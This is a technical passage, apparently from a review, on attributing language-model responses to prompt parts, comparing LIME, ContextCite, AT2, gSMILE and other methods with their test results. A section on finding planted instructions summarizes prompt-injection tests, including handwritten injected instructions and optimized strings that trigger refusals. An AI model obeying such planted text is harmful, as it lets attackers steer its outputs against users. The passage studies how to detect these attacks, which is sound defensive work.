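GlobEnc put the halves in the expected order on all three tasks. DecompX was the best of the three rankings on maths but failed on sentiment, where its top half did worse than both a random half and its own bottom half. Surprisal also did better than chance on maths and much worse than chance on sentiment. A ranking that works for one task can therefore mislead on another, and a compressor's average score would hide this.

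Comparing halves tests a ranking more clearly than comparing larger shares. The top 80% and the bottom 80% of a prompt have at least three-quarters of their tokens in common, so the bottom 80% can do well even if the ranking is right. o3-mini still classified 91.4% of the texts correctly with GlobEnc's bottom 80%.

Raiyan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the harm from deleting tokens. If a prompt loses a set D of q tokens, the increase in the model's loss is at most

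C · (sum of the scores of the tokens in D) + (γ/2) · q(q − 1)

where C and γ are constants for the task. The second term allows for deletions that do more harm together than separately. The proof assumes that a token's score, multiplied by C, is never smaller than the harm of deleting that token alone. This is close to assuming that the scores are faithful, and a low-scoring "not" could violate it. Raiyan and colleagues say openly that they didn't check whether scores from a small BERT model satisfy the assumption for the much larger models that answer the prompts. They advise against using their method on prompts where every constraint matters.

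Rankings derived from the model's own answer can pass this kind of test. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) ranked the tokens in 100 worked solutions to MATH dataset problems by how much the model's computation of the answer depended on them. Keeping the top-ranked tokens worked better than keeping random ones or choosing by position, at every level of compression. The paper ranked reasoning tokens rather than prompt tokens, but its ranking is based on how much the answer depends on each token, which surprisal does not measure.

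### Using attribution to prune

*ProCut* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead measures influence before compressing the prompt. It divides a prompt template into sections, such as "You are an expert in {domain}", the worked examples and the question. It runs versions with some sections missing, computes each section's effect on the task score, and removes the sections with the smallest effects. ContextCite's scores can be used to prune retrieved documents in the same way.

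Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 mini on 12 tasks, using 20 items per task to score the sections and up to 100 others to test the result. They averaged performance over templates that kept 25%, 50% and 75% of the sections:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| ProCut with Shapley values | 0.752 |
| ProCut with leave-one-out | 0.748 |
| Trying every combination of sections | 0.749 |
| Asking a language model to shorten the prompt | 0.462 |
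| Random sections | 0.343 |
| Selective Context | 0.090 |

Shapley values average a section's effect over many combinations of the other sections, but here they did no better than removing one section at a time, which left little room for improvement with five sections or fewer.

Surprisal did far worse than chance, probably because it often discarded the question. The question was by far the most influential section, contributing between 0.519 and 1.000 to the score across datasets. This also makes the test rather easy, since a rule that always kept the question would beat a random choice. The smaller effects are more informative. Worked examples added 0.199 on GSM8K, while the role-playing line and the request to think step by step changed the score by less than 0.04 on every dataset.

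These numbers estimate how much each section contributes to the task score, averaged over many inputs. A section that makes every answer longer or more polite would get an attribution of zero if the answers stayed correct. ProCut can therefore identify which sections improve accuracy, but not which ones shaped a particular response.

### Why an unchanged score proves little

A shortened prompt can score as well as the original even when the dropped tokens influenced individual answers, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before and after pruning, but eight correct answers have become wrong and eight wrong answers have become correct. The dropped tokens influenced at least 16 answers.

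Even when every final answer stays the same, it may have become less probable, or the rest of the response may be very different. Johnson (2026), in *Compression Method Matters*, a study published in March, measured one such change, the length of the output. It covers 5,400 calls to three models, with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. When Johnson kept only 30% of each prompt, DeepSeek-Chat's responses grew as follows:

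| Dataset | Tokens with the full prompt | Tokens with 30% of the prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming tasks described in words) | 18.1 | 1,020.4 | 56 |
| HumanEval (programming tasks that start with code) | 25.0 | 131.0 | 5 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 59.9 | 684.4 | 11 |

Most of the MBPP responses reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, so the true increase would be larger. GPT-4o-mini's responses only about doubled in average length across the three datasets. Johnson's compressor simply kept the first words of each prompt, so the study doesn't test surprisal. Compression harmed MBPP prompts most because they begin with a general request and describe the task in the middle. The compressor kept "Write a Python function to solve" but cut the description of what to solve. Johnson's measure of how much of the instruction remains uses assumed weights, so it illustrates this explanation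 but doesn't confirm it. The changes in length, however, are measured, and a benchmark that scores only correctness would miss them.

Redundancy can also keep the score high after tokens are dropped, just as it can make leave-one-out miss words that matter. Ranking by surprisal makes this more likely, because the second copy of a repeated fact is easy to predict from the first and so ranks low. The model may also know the answer from training or guess it from the remaining words. Raiyan and colleagues suggest that their models had seen some of the test questions before, which could explain why random and bottom-ranked tokens worked so well, but they acknowledge that leftover clues and general knowledge could also explain it. In either case, the model might have used a dropped token when it was present and reached the same answer another way when it was missing.

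Small tests add to the uncertainty. In one of LinkedIn's production systems, Xu and colleagues cut a prompt from over 2,200 tokens to about 300, and performance on 46 labeled examples improved slightly. If one of the removed instructions mattered for 3% of inputs, there would be about a one in four chance that none of the 46 examples needed it.

To check whether the dropped tokens influenced a particular response, a developer can compute the response's code length under the full and the shortened prompt. If the code is longer under the shortened prompt, the dropped tokens influenced the response as a group. Otherwise, the developer still has to remove them in smaller groups, because tokens with opposite effects can cancel out.

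## Fitting a linear surrogate: LIME and ContextCite

A prompt token's surprisal does not depend on the response, and leave-one-out can miss words that hide each other's effect. Surrogate methods remove many random groups of words and fit a simple formula to the resulting outputs, which avoids the first problem and reduces the second. A linear surrogate adds up the coefficients of the words left in the prompt, and each word's coefficient is its attribution score.

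### The LIME algorithm

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to explain classifiers, which are programs that assign an input to a category. LIME describes each altered text by a mask z, a list with a 1 for every word kept and a 0 for every word removed. It works as follows:

1. Pick a random number of words to keep, choose that many words at random, and remove the rest. Repeat this N times.
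2. Run the model on each altered text and record its output f(z), such as the probability of the original answer.
3. Give each mask a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered text and the original, and σ is the width of the kernel. For text, D is the cosine distance.
4. Choose up to K words using the lasso, a regression with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty sets the coefficients of less useful words to exactly zero.
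5. Fit the coefficients of the chosen words again without the penalty, by minimizing Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]².

Here g is the surrogate model:

g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

The coefficient w₁ is the score of the first word. The constant b, which the paper's formula leaves out, is the predicted output with every word removed.

The kernel makes the surrogate local, meaning it fits best for texts close to the original. The packing prompt about rain in Oslo has 12 words. With σ = 0.25, a mask that keeps 11 of them has a weight of 0.97, one that keeps six has 0.25, and one that keeps three has 0.02. With σ = 1, the three-word mask has a weight of 0.78, so it counts about three-quarters as much as the original.

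Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten words for any product review, so they knew which words mattered. With 15,000 masks per review, LIME found more than 90% of these words for both logistic regression and decision trees. A baseline that removed words one after another did much worse on the decision trees, because changing a single word often left the prediction the same. The test measured only whether the important words were among the ten that LIME listed, not whether LIME ranked them correctly.

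LIME also showed that an accurate classifier was relying on words unrelated to its task. The classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects.

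These classifiers took little compute to run. LIME could use 5,000 masks to explain a random forest's prediction in under three seconds on a laptop. Using 5,000 masks with a language model requires 5,000 passes through the model for a single response.

### Two words, two relationships

A linear surrogate can give the same scores to words that affect the output in opposite ways. Suppose a prompt has two words that matter, A and B, and we score the output 1 if the model gives its original answer and 0 if it doesn't.

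| Words kept | Output if either word suffices | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

If all four masks have equal weight, the coefficient of A is the average output with A minus the average output without it. This is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if either word suffices, and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 if both are needed. B has the same coefficient in each case.

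| Scores of A and B | Either word suffices | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Linear fit | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The coefficients therefore don't distinguish the two cases, although a developer editing the prompt could safely delete A in the first but not in the second. Leave-one-out does distinguish them, but in the first case it gives both words scores near zero, as if neither mattered. Using both methods is better than using either alone, because a word with a high coefficient and a leave-one-out score near zero probably has a substitute elsewhere in the prompt.

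The constant b is 0.25 if either word suffices and −0.25 if both are needed, so it distinguishes the two cases. Every prediction is wrong by 0.25 in both cases, which shows that the words interact. Shapley values have the same weakness as the coefficients, giving each word 0.5 in both cases. JoPA measures the effect of masking the two words together, so it doesn't split that effect between them.

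The problem grows with the number of words. If any one of m words suffices, each gets a coefficient of (1/2)^(m−1), because a word changes the output only when the mask has removed all the others. The coefficient is the same if all m words are needed, because a word then changes the output only when the mask has kept all the others. With five words, it is about 0.06. Each word of a five-word instruction that stops working when any word is missing could therefore rank below a word with a modest effect of its own.

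### Kernel width and random seeds

The scores in the two-word example also depend on how the masks are weighted. Suppose a kernel gives the full prompt a weight of 1, each mask that removes one word 0.5, and the mask that removes both 0.1. The linear fit then gives A and B scores of 0.2 each if either word suffices and 0.8 each if both are needed. These are closer to the leave-one-out scores of 0 and 1 because the mask that removes both words has little weight. A narrower kernel would bring them even closer.

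Changing the kernel can therefore change the ranking. Suppose a third word, C, always adds 0.3 to the output, and removing C reduces a mask's weight by the same factor whichever other words are missing. If either A or B suffices, each scores 0.5 with equal weights, above C's 0.3, but 0.2 with the kernel, below C's 0.3. Both rankings are valid. The kernel's ranking describes small edits to the prompt, while the equal-weight ranking describes removals of any size, so a LIME score is hard to interpret without knowing the kernel.

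Because LIME draws its masks at random, two runs on the same prompt can also give different scores. In the two-word example with equal weights, A and B should have the same score. With 32 random masks, their estimated scores differ by about 0.1 on average, and the random seed determines which word ranks first. The average gap falls to about 0.05 with 128 masks and to less than 0.01 with 5,000.

This variation occurs even if the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, because words interact in ways a linear formula can't represent. If the output were an exact sum of the words' effects, a fit without a penalty would recover the same coefficients from any large enough set of masks. If the model samples its answers, that randomness adds further variation.

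On a long prompt, LIME's kernel can make its estimates more sensitive to sampling noise by reducing the weight of distant masks, although Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of this weighting. LIME picks the number of words to keep uniformly at random, so only about one mask in 20 removes five or fewer words from a 100-word prompt. If a narrow kernel gives almost no weight to the other masks, 1,000 masks provide about as much information as 50, which is too few to estimate 100 coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also argues that users shouldn't overlook the uncertainty in fitting LIME explanations.

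Running LIME with several seeds shows how much the ranking depends on which masks were sampled. But a stable ranking can still be unfaithful, because sampling more masks makes the ranking more stable without making the language model linear. A better check of faithfulness is to leave some masks out of the fit and test how well the surrogate predicts the language model's outputs on those masked prompts.

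### What ContextCite changes

ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, adapts LIME to responses that a language model writes from a long context, such as an article or a set of retrieved documents.

| | LIME | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|
| Parts scored | Words | Sentences, by default |
| Output to predict | Probability of a class | Logit of the response's probability |
| Random masks | Pick how many words to keep, then which | Keep each sentence with probability 1/2 |
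| Weights | Higher for masks near the original | Equal |
| Fit | Lasso to choose K words, then least squares | Lasso alone |
| Number of masks | Often thousands | 32 to 256 |

The logit of a probability p is log[p/(1 − p)]. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use it because it can take any value, as a sum of coefficients can, whereas a probability must lie between 0 and 1. A fall in p from 0.95 to 0.60 lowers the logit by 2.54 but the natural log-probability by only 0.46, so the logit is more sensitive to changes in the probability of a response that was almost certain. For a long response, whose probability is tiny, the logit and log-probability are nearly equal.

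The lasso lets ContextCite use so few masks. Ordinary least squares needs at least as many masks as sentences, but the lasso can work with fewer if most coefficients are zero. To check whether few sentences matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed single sentences and counted those that changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. The number was often small even when the context was long. In theory, the number of masks has to grow in proportion to k · log(d), where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. Going from 100 sentences to 10,000 therefore only doubles the number of masks needed if k stays the same.

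In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. With 32 masks, ContextCite identified two sentences as mainly responsible for the answer. The logits for random masks fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences remained. The effect of removing both sentences was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so the linear surrogate fitted well.

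Repeated information is harder to attribute. Suppose five sentences in a context state the same fact and any one of them is enough for the model to answer. A random mask removes all five with probability 1/32, so there is about a 36% chance that none of 32 masks removes them all. In that case the data contain no evidence that the fact matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the linear assumption may fail when many sentences contain the same information, and suggest measuring the LDS on held-out masks before trusting the scores.

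Scores vary widely between responses. The highest score was 34.3 for part of a news summary, but only 0.0391 for a statement that Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party of Australia. The second score may be low because the article repeated his party many times or because the model knew it from training, and we can't tell which from the scores. The size of the top score therefore matters as well as the ranking, since some sentence will always come first.

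ContextCite can score each sentence of a response separately using the same masks, so scoring extra sentences takes very little computation. However, it keeps the earlier parts of the response fixed, so a statement inferred from one of them, such as an age worked out from a year of birth, may get no attribution to the context.

### How well ContextCite predicts removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets:

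| Dataset | Task | Average sentences | Most sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | Answer a question from a Wikipedia article | 166 | 872 |
| HotpotQA | Combine facts from several documents | 42 | 94 |
| CNN DailyMail | Summarize a news article | 32 | 172 |

The ContextCite paper compares its method with leave-one-out, average attention, gradient size, and the similarity between each context sentence and the response. It reports the top-k drop for k = 1, 3 and 5, and the LDS, for each sentence of the response. With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or outperformed these methods, and using 64, 128 or 256 masks improved it further. The pattern also held for Mistral-7B, for MS MARCO (another question-answering dataset), and in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B.

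How much computation ContextCite saves over leave-one-out depends on the length of the context. Leave-one-out needs one pass per sentence, which is about as many passes as 32 masks on an average CNN DailyMail article and five times as many on an average TyDi QA article. ContextCite can't beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, so its advantage in accuracy has to come from larger groups of sentences. The LDS also somewhat favors ContextCite, because it tests predictions on the same kind of random removals that ContextCite learns from.

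When ContextCite scored individual words on DROP, a dataset of questions that require reasoning about a paragraph, its LDS was lower than for sentences, but it still matched or outperformed the other methods. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the LDS was lower because a statement may depend on many words, so fewer coefficients are zero, and because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. The second reason fits the earlier calculation that a mask removing half the words leaves a five-word phrase intact only once in 32 times. 32 masks are probably too few for ranking words.

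They also compared ContextCite's equal weights with Kernel SHAP, which uses a kernel designed to make the coefficients estimate Shapley values. Its weight for a mask that keeps m of d sentences is

(d − 1) / [C(d, m) · m · (d − m)]

where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m sentences from d. This gives the largest weights to masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing. ContextCite found sentences with larger top-k drops, especially when there were few masks.

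### Finding planted instructions

ContextCite's overall success rate of more than 95% at ranking planted hostile instructions first hides differences between the three kinds of attack that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested:

| Model | Planted text | Prompts | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Handwritten instruction | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | Optimized string that causes a refusal | 22 | 85% | 85% |
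| Llama-3-8B | Instruction inside an optimized wrapper | 91 | 99% | 100% |

The overall figure appears to come from pooling the prompts, about two-thirds of which belong to the Llama-3-8B test. The two lower rates are also very uncertain because they come from only about 20 prompts. Only about 2% of 1,000 attempts to optimize a string for Phi-3-mini made the model refuse to summarize the article, and the test used only the prompts from those attempts.

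ContextCite missed planted text mainly when the text had a small effect on the model's answer. In one case, the planted text was an instruction to mention 10-ball in an answer about a Japanese pool player. The model mentioned it but otherwise gave its usual answer, and ContextCite did not rank the instruction first.

Another apparent miss was probably correct. In an article about a town in New York, ContextCite ranked the optimized string below a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. Phi-3-mini refused to summarize this article even without the string. Running every prompt without its planted text would have excluded this case from the test.

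### Removing only a few words at a time

MExGen, the multi-level method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, uses a version of LIME called C-LIME, which removes at most two or three units (sentences, phrases or words) from each altered prompt. It uses five to ten altered prompts per unit, so the number of altered prompts grows in proportion to the number of units. C-LIME also replaces LIME's kernel with one that gives the altered prompts missing one unit the same total weight as those missing two, and so on. It uses no penalty, so every unit gets a score.

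This limit makes C-LIME better suited to phrases that need all their words. If an instruction stops working when any of its five words is missing, each word gets a high score, because most masks that remove one leave the other four in place. But the limit makes C-LIME worse at handling repeated information. If five sentences state the same fact, no mask removes them all, so each scores zero.

MExGen's refinement from large units to small ones can start from paragraphs and go down through sentences and phrases to words:

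1. Score the current units.
2. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1.
3. Select the units that are among the k highest and also above a threshold.
4. Split the selected units into smaller ones, keep the others whole, and score everything again.

For example, an article might have 30 sentences of ten phrases each. Scoring all 300 phrases with ten calls per unit takes 3,000 calls. Scoring the sentences first takes 300. Splitting the three highest-scoring sentences into phrases leaves 27 sentences and 30 phrases, which take another 570 calls to score, for a total of 870. The saving depends on the first stage finding the right sentences, because a phrase in a low-scoring sentence never gets its own score.

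Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the highest-scoring units until 20% of the tokens were gone, measuring how much the response's score fell as they went. The table shows the area under the curve of these drops, so higher is better. XSUM and CNN/DM are collections of news articles to summarize, and SQuAD contains questions about short passages. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values by removing only neighboring units, and PartitionSHAP is an existing tool that divides the text into spans.

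| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| CNN/DM, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| CNN/DM, Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 |
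| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 |

The three methods inside MExGen outperformed PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight cases. The three differed much less from one another. C-LIME was never more than 2.5 points ahead of leave-one-out, though it needed five to ten times as many calls at the stages where the two methods differed. For Flan-UL2 and Llama-3-8B, all three methods used leave-one-out to choose which sentences to break up, which made their results more alike. Choosing the right units and refining them seems to have mattered more than the surrogate.

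C-LIME clearly outperformed ordinary LIME when both used the same units and number of calls, though Monteiro Paes and colleagues could make this comparison only for DistilBART on XSUM. Differences between the experiments may explain why ContextCite still succeeded with masks that remove half the context. ContextCite mostly removed whole sentences, while this test included phrases, and deleting half the phrases leaves text that few people would write. ContextCite's lasso also needs fewer masks when only a few units matter.

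MExGen's rankings were also more faithful than the models' own rankings. When Granite-3.3-8B was asked to list the parts of an XSUM article that mattered most for its summary, its list scored 9.5, compared with 18.9 for C-LIME. The gap was much smaller on CNN/DM, where DeepSeek-V3's list scored 13.5 and C-LIME scored 14.1. DeepSeek-V3's larger size may not fully explain the smaller gap, because the two tests also measured changes in the response differently.

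In a user study, 88 people who worked with language models at a large technology company compared explanations of DistilBART's summaries. Significantly more of them chose C-LIME than L-SHAP as the better explanation of the summary, although the two performed about equally in the automated tests. They also favored explanations based on BERTScore over those based on log-probabilities, by 57% to 35% for perceived faithfulness and 64% to 31% for overall preference.

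Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that having access only to the text of the responses may sometimes involve no loss. The study doesn't support this, because the participants saw highlighted articles and couldn't check which passages had affected the model, so their answers measure plausibility. In the automated tests, log-probabilities gave the explanations that held up best across different measures of change, and the researchers recommend using them when available.

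### Predicting removals from attention

ContextCite and C-LIME must fit a new surrogate for every response. AT2 (Attribution with Attention), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, fits one surrogate per language model and reuses it, but needs access to the model's attention weights.

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, and each head has its own attention weights. Averaging all the heads gives useful and irrelevant ones the same importance. AT2 instead learns a coefficient θ for every head and computes the score of a part of the prompt as

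score = Σ θ(h) · a(h)

where the sum runs over all heads h. The attention a(h) is the total that head h gives to the tokens in that part, averaged over the tokens of the response.

Suppose a model has two heads. The first gives 0.3 of its attention to sentence 1 and 0.1 to sentence 2, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.5. Averaging across the heads gives the sentences scores of 0.2 and 0.3, so sentence 2 ranks first. If removals during training show that the first head is much more informative, AT2 might learn coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, which change the scores to 0.28 and 0.14 and rank sentence 1 first.

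To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and made 32 random removals from each. They adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the remaining parts' summed scores and the logit of the response's probability. AT2 is therefore still a linear surrogate for the effects of removals, but it needs only attention weights to score a new prompt.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets of articles and documents. They also tested whether it could attribute DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's answers to the reasoning the model wrote first. On the top-5 drop and the LDS, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's method with many masks. It consistently outperformed gradients and average attention, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Training on a general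 collection of instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself, so a developer may not need to retrain AT2 for each new kind of prompt.

The two methods have very different costs:

| | ContextCite with 32 masks | AT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the model for training | 0 | about 64,000 |
| Cost per response | 32 passes | less than half a pass |

AT2 takes less total computation than ContextCite after about 2,000 responses, or after about 250 if ContextCite uses 256 masks. It suits a service that attributes many responses from one open model. ContextCite takes less computation for a few responses or for a model that changes often.

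Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to prune passages from HotpotQA prompts before the model answered again. Across 4,000 examples, pruning with AT2's scores improved the answers more than pruning with scores from 32 masks per example. This is evidence that AT2 finds useful passages, but answer quality doesn't directly measure faithfulness, because removing distracting text can also improve answers.

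AT2 can't distinguish the two cases in the two-word example either, since it adds up one score per word. It also doesn't remove any words from the prompt it is explaining, so it can't detect when its scores are wrong for an unusual prompt. Removing the top-scoring words and rescoring the response takes one extra pass and shows whether those words mattered as a group.

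## Explaining closed models from text or from a substitute model

ContextCite and AT2 both rely on the probability of the response, which many closed models don't return. Three recent methods work without it. gSMILE sends altered prompts to the closed model and compares the texts that come back. RoPE-LIME takes a single response from the closed model and scores it with a smaller open model. ESCI trains a network on thousands of the closed model's responses and then makes no further calls. Their scores describe different things:

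| Method | Calls to the closed model | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| gSMILE | One per altered prompt | The closed model's answer changed when the part was missing |
| RoPE-LIME | One | Another model's predictions of the response changed when the part was missing |
| ESCI | About 20,000 for training, then none | The part is of a kind that usually goes with such a response |

### gSMILE and the Wasserstein distance

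Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, adapted LIME to free text:

1. Make altered prompts by keeping, removing or replacing individual words, and have the model answer each one.
2. Measure the distance Δ between the original answer and each new answer.
3. Measure the distance between the original prompt and each altered prompt, and turn it into a weight with LIME's kernel.
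4. Fit a linear formula that predicts Δ from the words kept, using those weights.

Keeping an important word makes the new answer more like the original, so the word's coefficient is negative, and the size of the coefficient measures the word's importance.

Both distances are Wasserstein distances, which measure the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. Work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. For texts, gSMILE uses a version called Word Mover's Distance. Each word is a point in an embedding space, where words with similar meanings lie close together, and each word in a text carries an equal share of the text's total weight.

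Suppose the original answer is "Pack an umbrella" and a new answer is "Bring a raincoat". Without the articles, each answer has two words, each with a weight of 0.5. If "pack" is 0.4 from "bring" and "umbrella" is 0.6 from "raincoat", the distance between the answers is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Matching "pack" with "raincoat" instead would give a larger total, so that matching isn't used.

This handles paraphrases better than NCD, which depends on repeated strings of characters, but it also handles reversed answers poorly. Changing two of the 13 words in the earlier answer about visiting a museum reverses its meaning, yet if each of those words moves 0.6, the distance is only 0.09. Word order has no effect, so the distance between "Oslo is warmer than Rome" and "Rome is warmer than Oslo" is 0.

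gSMILE also computes a p-value for each new answer and excludes altered prompts whose answers don't differ significantly from the original. This is a mistake if the aim is to rank words. An altered prompt that leaves the answer unchanged is evidence that the missing words didn't matter, and excluding it discards that evidence. The test also pools the words of just two answers, so a small p-value shows that the two texts differ, which could happen by chance when a model samples its answers. DBSA's comparison of two whole sets of answers avoids this problem.

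### How well gSMILE found the expected words

Dehghani and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 2.1, which are now old models. In ten prompts and their variations, they labeled each critical keyword 1 and every other word 0. In "What is the meaning of life?", the keywords were "meaning" and "life". They then compared the labels with scores from 64 altered prompts.

| | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 2.1 |
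|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Stability | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| R² with 32 altered prompts | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| R² with 64 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| R² with 256 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Accuracy is the share of words classified correctly. It overstates how well the method finds keywords, because marking none in "What is the meaning of life?" would still classify four of the six words correctly. F1 is stricter because it combines the share of keywords found with the share of selected words that are keywords. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen keyword scores higher than a randomly chosen non-keyword, so random scores give 0.5.

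An AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 is far better than chance, but the test is easy. A rule that ranked "meaning" and "life" above "what", "is", "the" and "of" would score 1.0 on the example prompt without using any model. The labels record which words people consider important, so the test measures how plausible the attributions seem to people.

To measure faithfulness, Dehghani and colleagues correlated the three models' AUROC values with their published benchmark accuracies and got 0.994. Two of the models have the same AUROC and nearly the same accuracy, so the correlation effectively compares Claude 2.1 with the other two. With three points, chance alone would produce a correlation this far from zero about 7% of the time. The correlation also doesn't test whether removing the highest-scored words changes a model's answer.

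To test stability, Dehghani and colleagues added a meaningless token to the end of ten prompts and compared the sets of important words before and after. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The result was 0.44, which is low for such a trivial change. For comparison, two sets of three words that share two have an index of 0.5.

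Some of this instability probably comes from randomness rather than the extra token. When Dehghani and colleagues repeated the analysis ten times on one unchanged prompt, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.066 for Llama and 0.033 for Claude. GPT-3.5 varied least in both tests.

The instability matters when people read small differences between scores as facts about the model. Dehghani and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the meaning of life from men's and from women's perspective. "Women" scored higher than "men", which they treat as a possible sign of bias. A higher score means only that the answers changed more without the word, and it takes repeated runs to tell whether a difference between single prompts is more than random variation.

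### How well a linear formula fits the answers

Fidelity is how closely the linear formula reproduces the measured distances. For "What is the meaning of life?", R², the share of the variation in those distances that the formula explains, was about 0.7 on all three models with 32 altered prompts and much lower with more. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that extra altered prompts may "dilute global attribution patterns". A simpler explanation is that 32 altered prompts are too few to test a formula with six word coefficients and a constant, which can match noise in so little data, especially when the kernel gives some of the prompts little weight.

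They also report an adjusted R², which accounts for the number of coefficients. It fell too, from 0.64 to 0.27 on GPT-3.5, when the number of altered prompts rose from 32 to 64. But the adjustment counts every altered prompt fully, regardless of its weight in the fit. Predicting the answers to altered prompts left out of the fit would show whether the fitted model generalizes.

There are only 64 ways to keep or remove six words, so a set of 256 altered prompts must contain repeats unless it also replaces words. The values for 256 prompts are therefore the most informative in the table. At that size, the summed effects of individual words explain less than half of the variation. Interactions between words and random differences between answers probably account for the rest.

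The evidence for using the Wasserstein distance instead of the cosine distance comes from the same small test. With about 30 altered prompts on GPT-3.5, R² was 0.71 when both distances were Wasserstein and 0.32 when both were cosine. Changing the distance between answers changes the quantity that the formula predicts, so the higher R² shows that the Wasserstein distance between answers was easier to predict, not that the word ranking was better.

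gSMILE takes only slightly more computation than ordinary LIME. With 60 altered prompts on GPT-3.5, gSMILE took 171 seconds and LIME took 157, because most of the time went to generating answers. Dehghani and colleagues list the computation needed to generate answers for 1,024 altered prompts per input as a limitation. But every gSMILE score comes from the closed model's own behavior, unlike scores from the methods that follow.

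### RoPE-LIME's proxy and kernel

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) avoids most of these calls by keeping the closed model's response fixed and running the masked prompts through an open proxy model. In the experiments, GPT-4o mini supplied the responses and Qwen-8B was the proxy. The proxy predicts the response token by token, once with the full prompt and once with each masked prompt. A linear surrogate is then trained to predict the KL divergence between the proxy's predictions with the full prompt and with each masked prompt.

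Keeping the response fixed removes the noise of regenerated text and makes it possible to detect changes too small to alter the most likely answer. But RoPE-LIME divides the absolute value of each coefficient by the sum of all the absolute values, so the final scores add up to 1 even if no part of the prompt mattered. This hides how large the top coefficient was, which ContextCite's scores preserve.

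The kernel gives more weight to masked prompts that the proxy represents in nearly the same way as the original prompt. The kernel uses rotary positional embeddings (RoPE), a common way for language models to record word order. RoPE groups the numbers that represent a token into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Two tokens five places apart therefore differ by the same rotation wherever they appear in the prompt.

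Picov and Goru describe each word or sentence by the average length r and average angle θ of its tokens' pairs. The distance between two parts is

d = √[ Σ (r − r′)² + Σ (θ − θ′)² ]

where the sums run over the pairs. A relaxed form of Word Mover's Distance then compares the two prompts. It lets each part move to the nearest part of the other prompt, even if several end up in the same place, which is much faster to compute. If a mask removes a sentence that closely resembles a remaining one, the sentence hardly has to move and the masked prompt keeps a high weight.

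The kernel's width is the median distance among the masked prompts, so at least half of them have a weight of 0.37 or more. This avoids the problem that LIME's fixed width can cause on long prompts. However, the published formula doesn't account for angles wrapping around, so it treats 179° and −179° as 358° apart instead of 2°. Picov and Goru also don't compare their kernel with an ordinary one, so its contribution to the results is unknown.

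### Sparse-K sampling

Sparse-K, RoPE-LIME's sampling scheme, limits both the number of masks and the number of parts active in each. For a prompt with M parts, the number of active parts k is √M, 2√M or 4√M, and the number of masks is

N = c · log k

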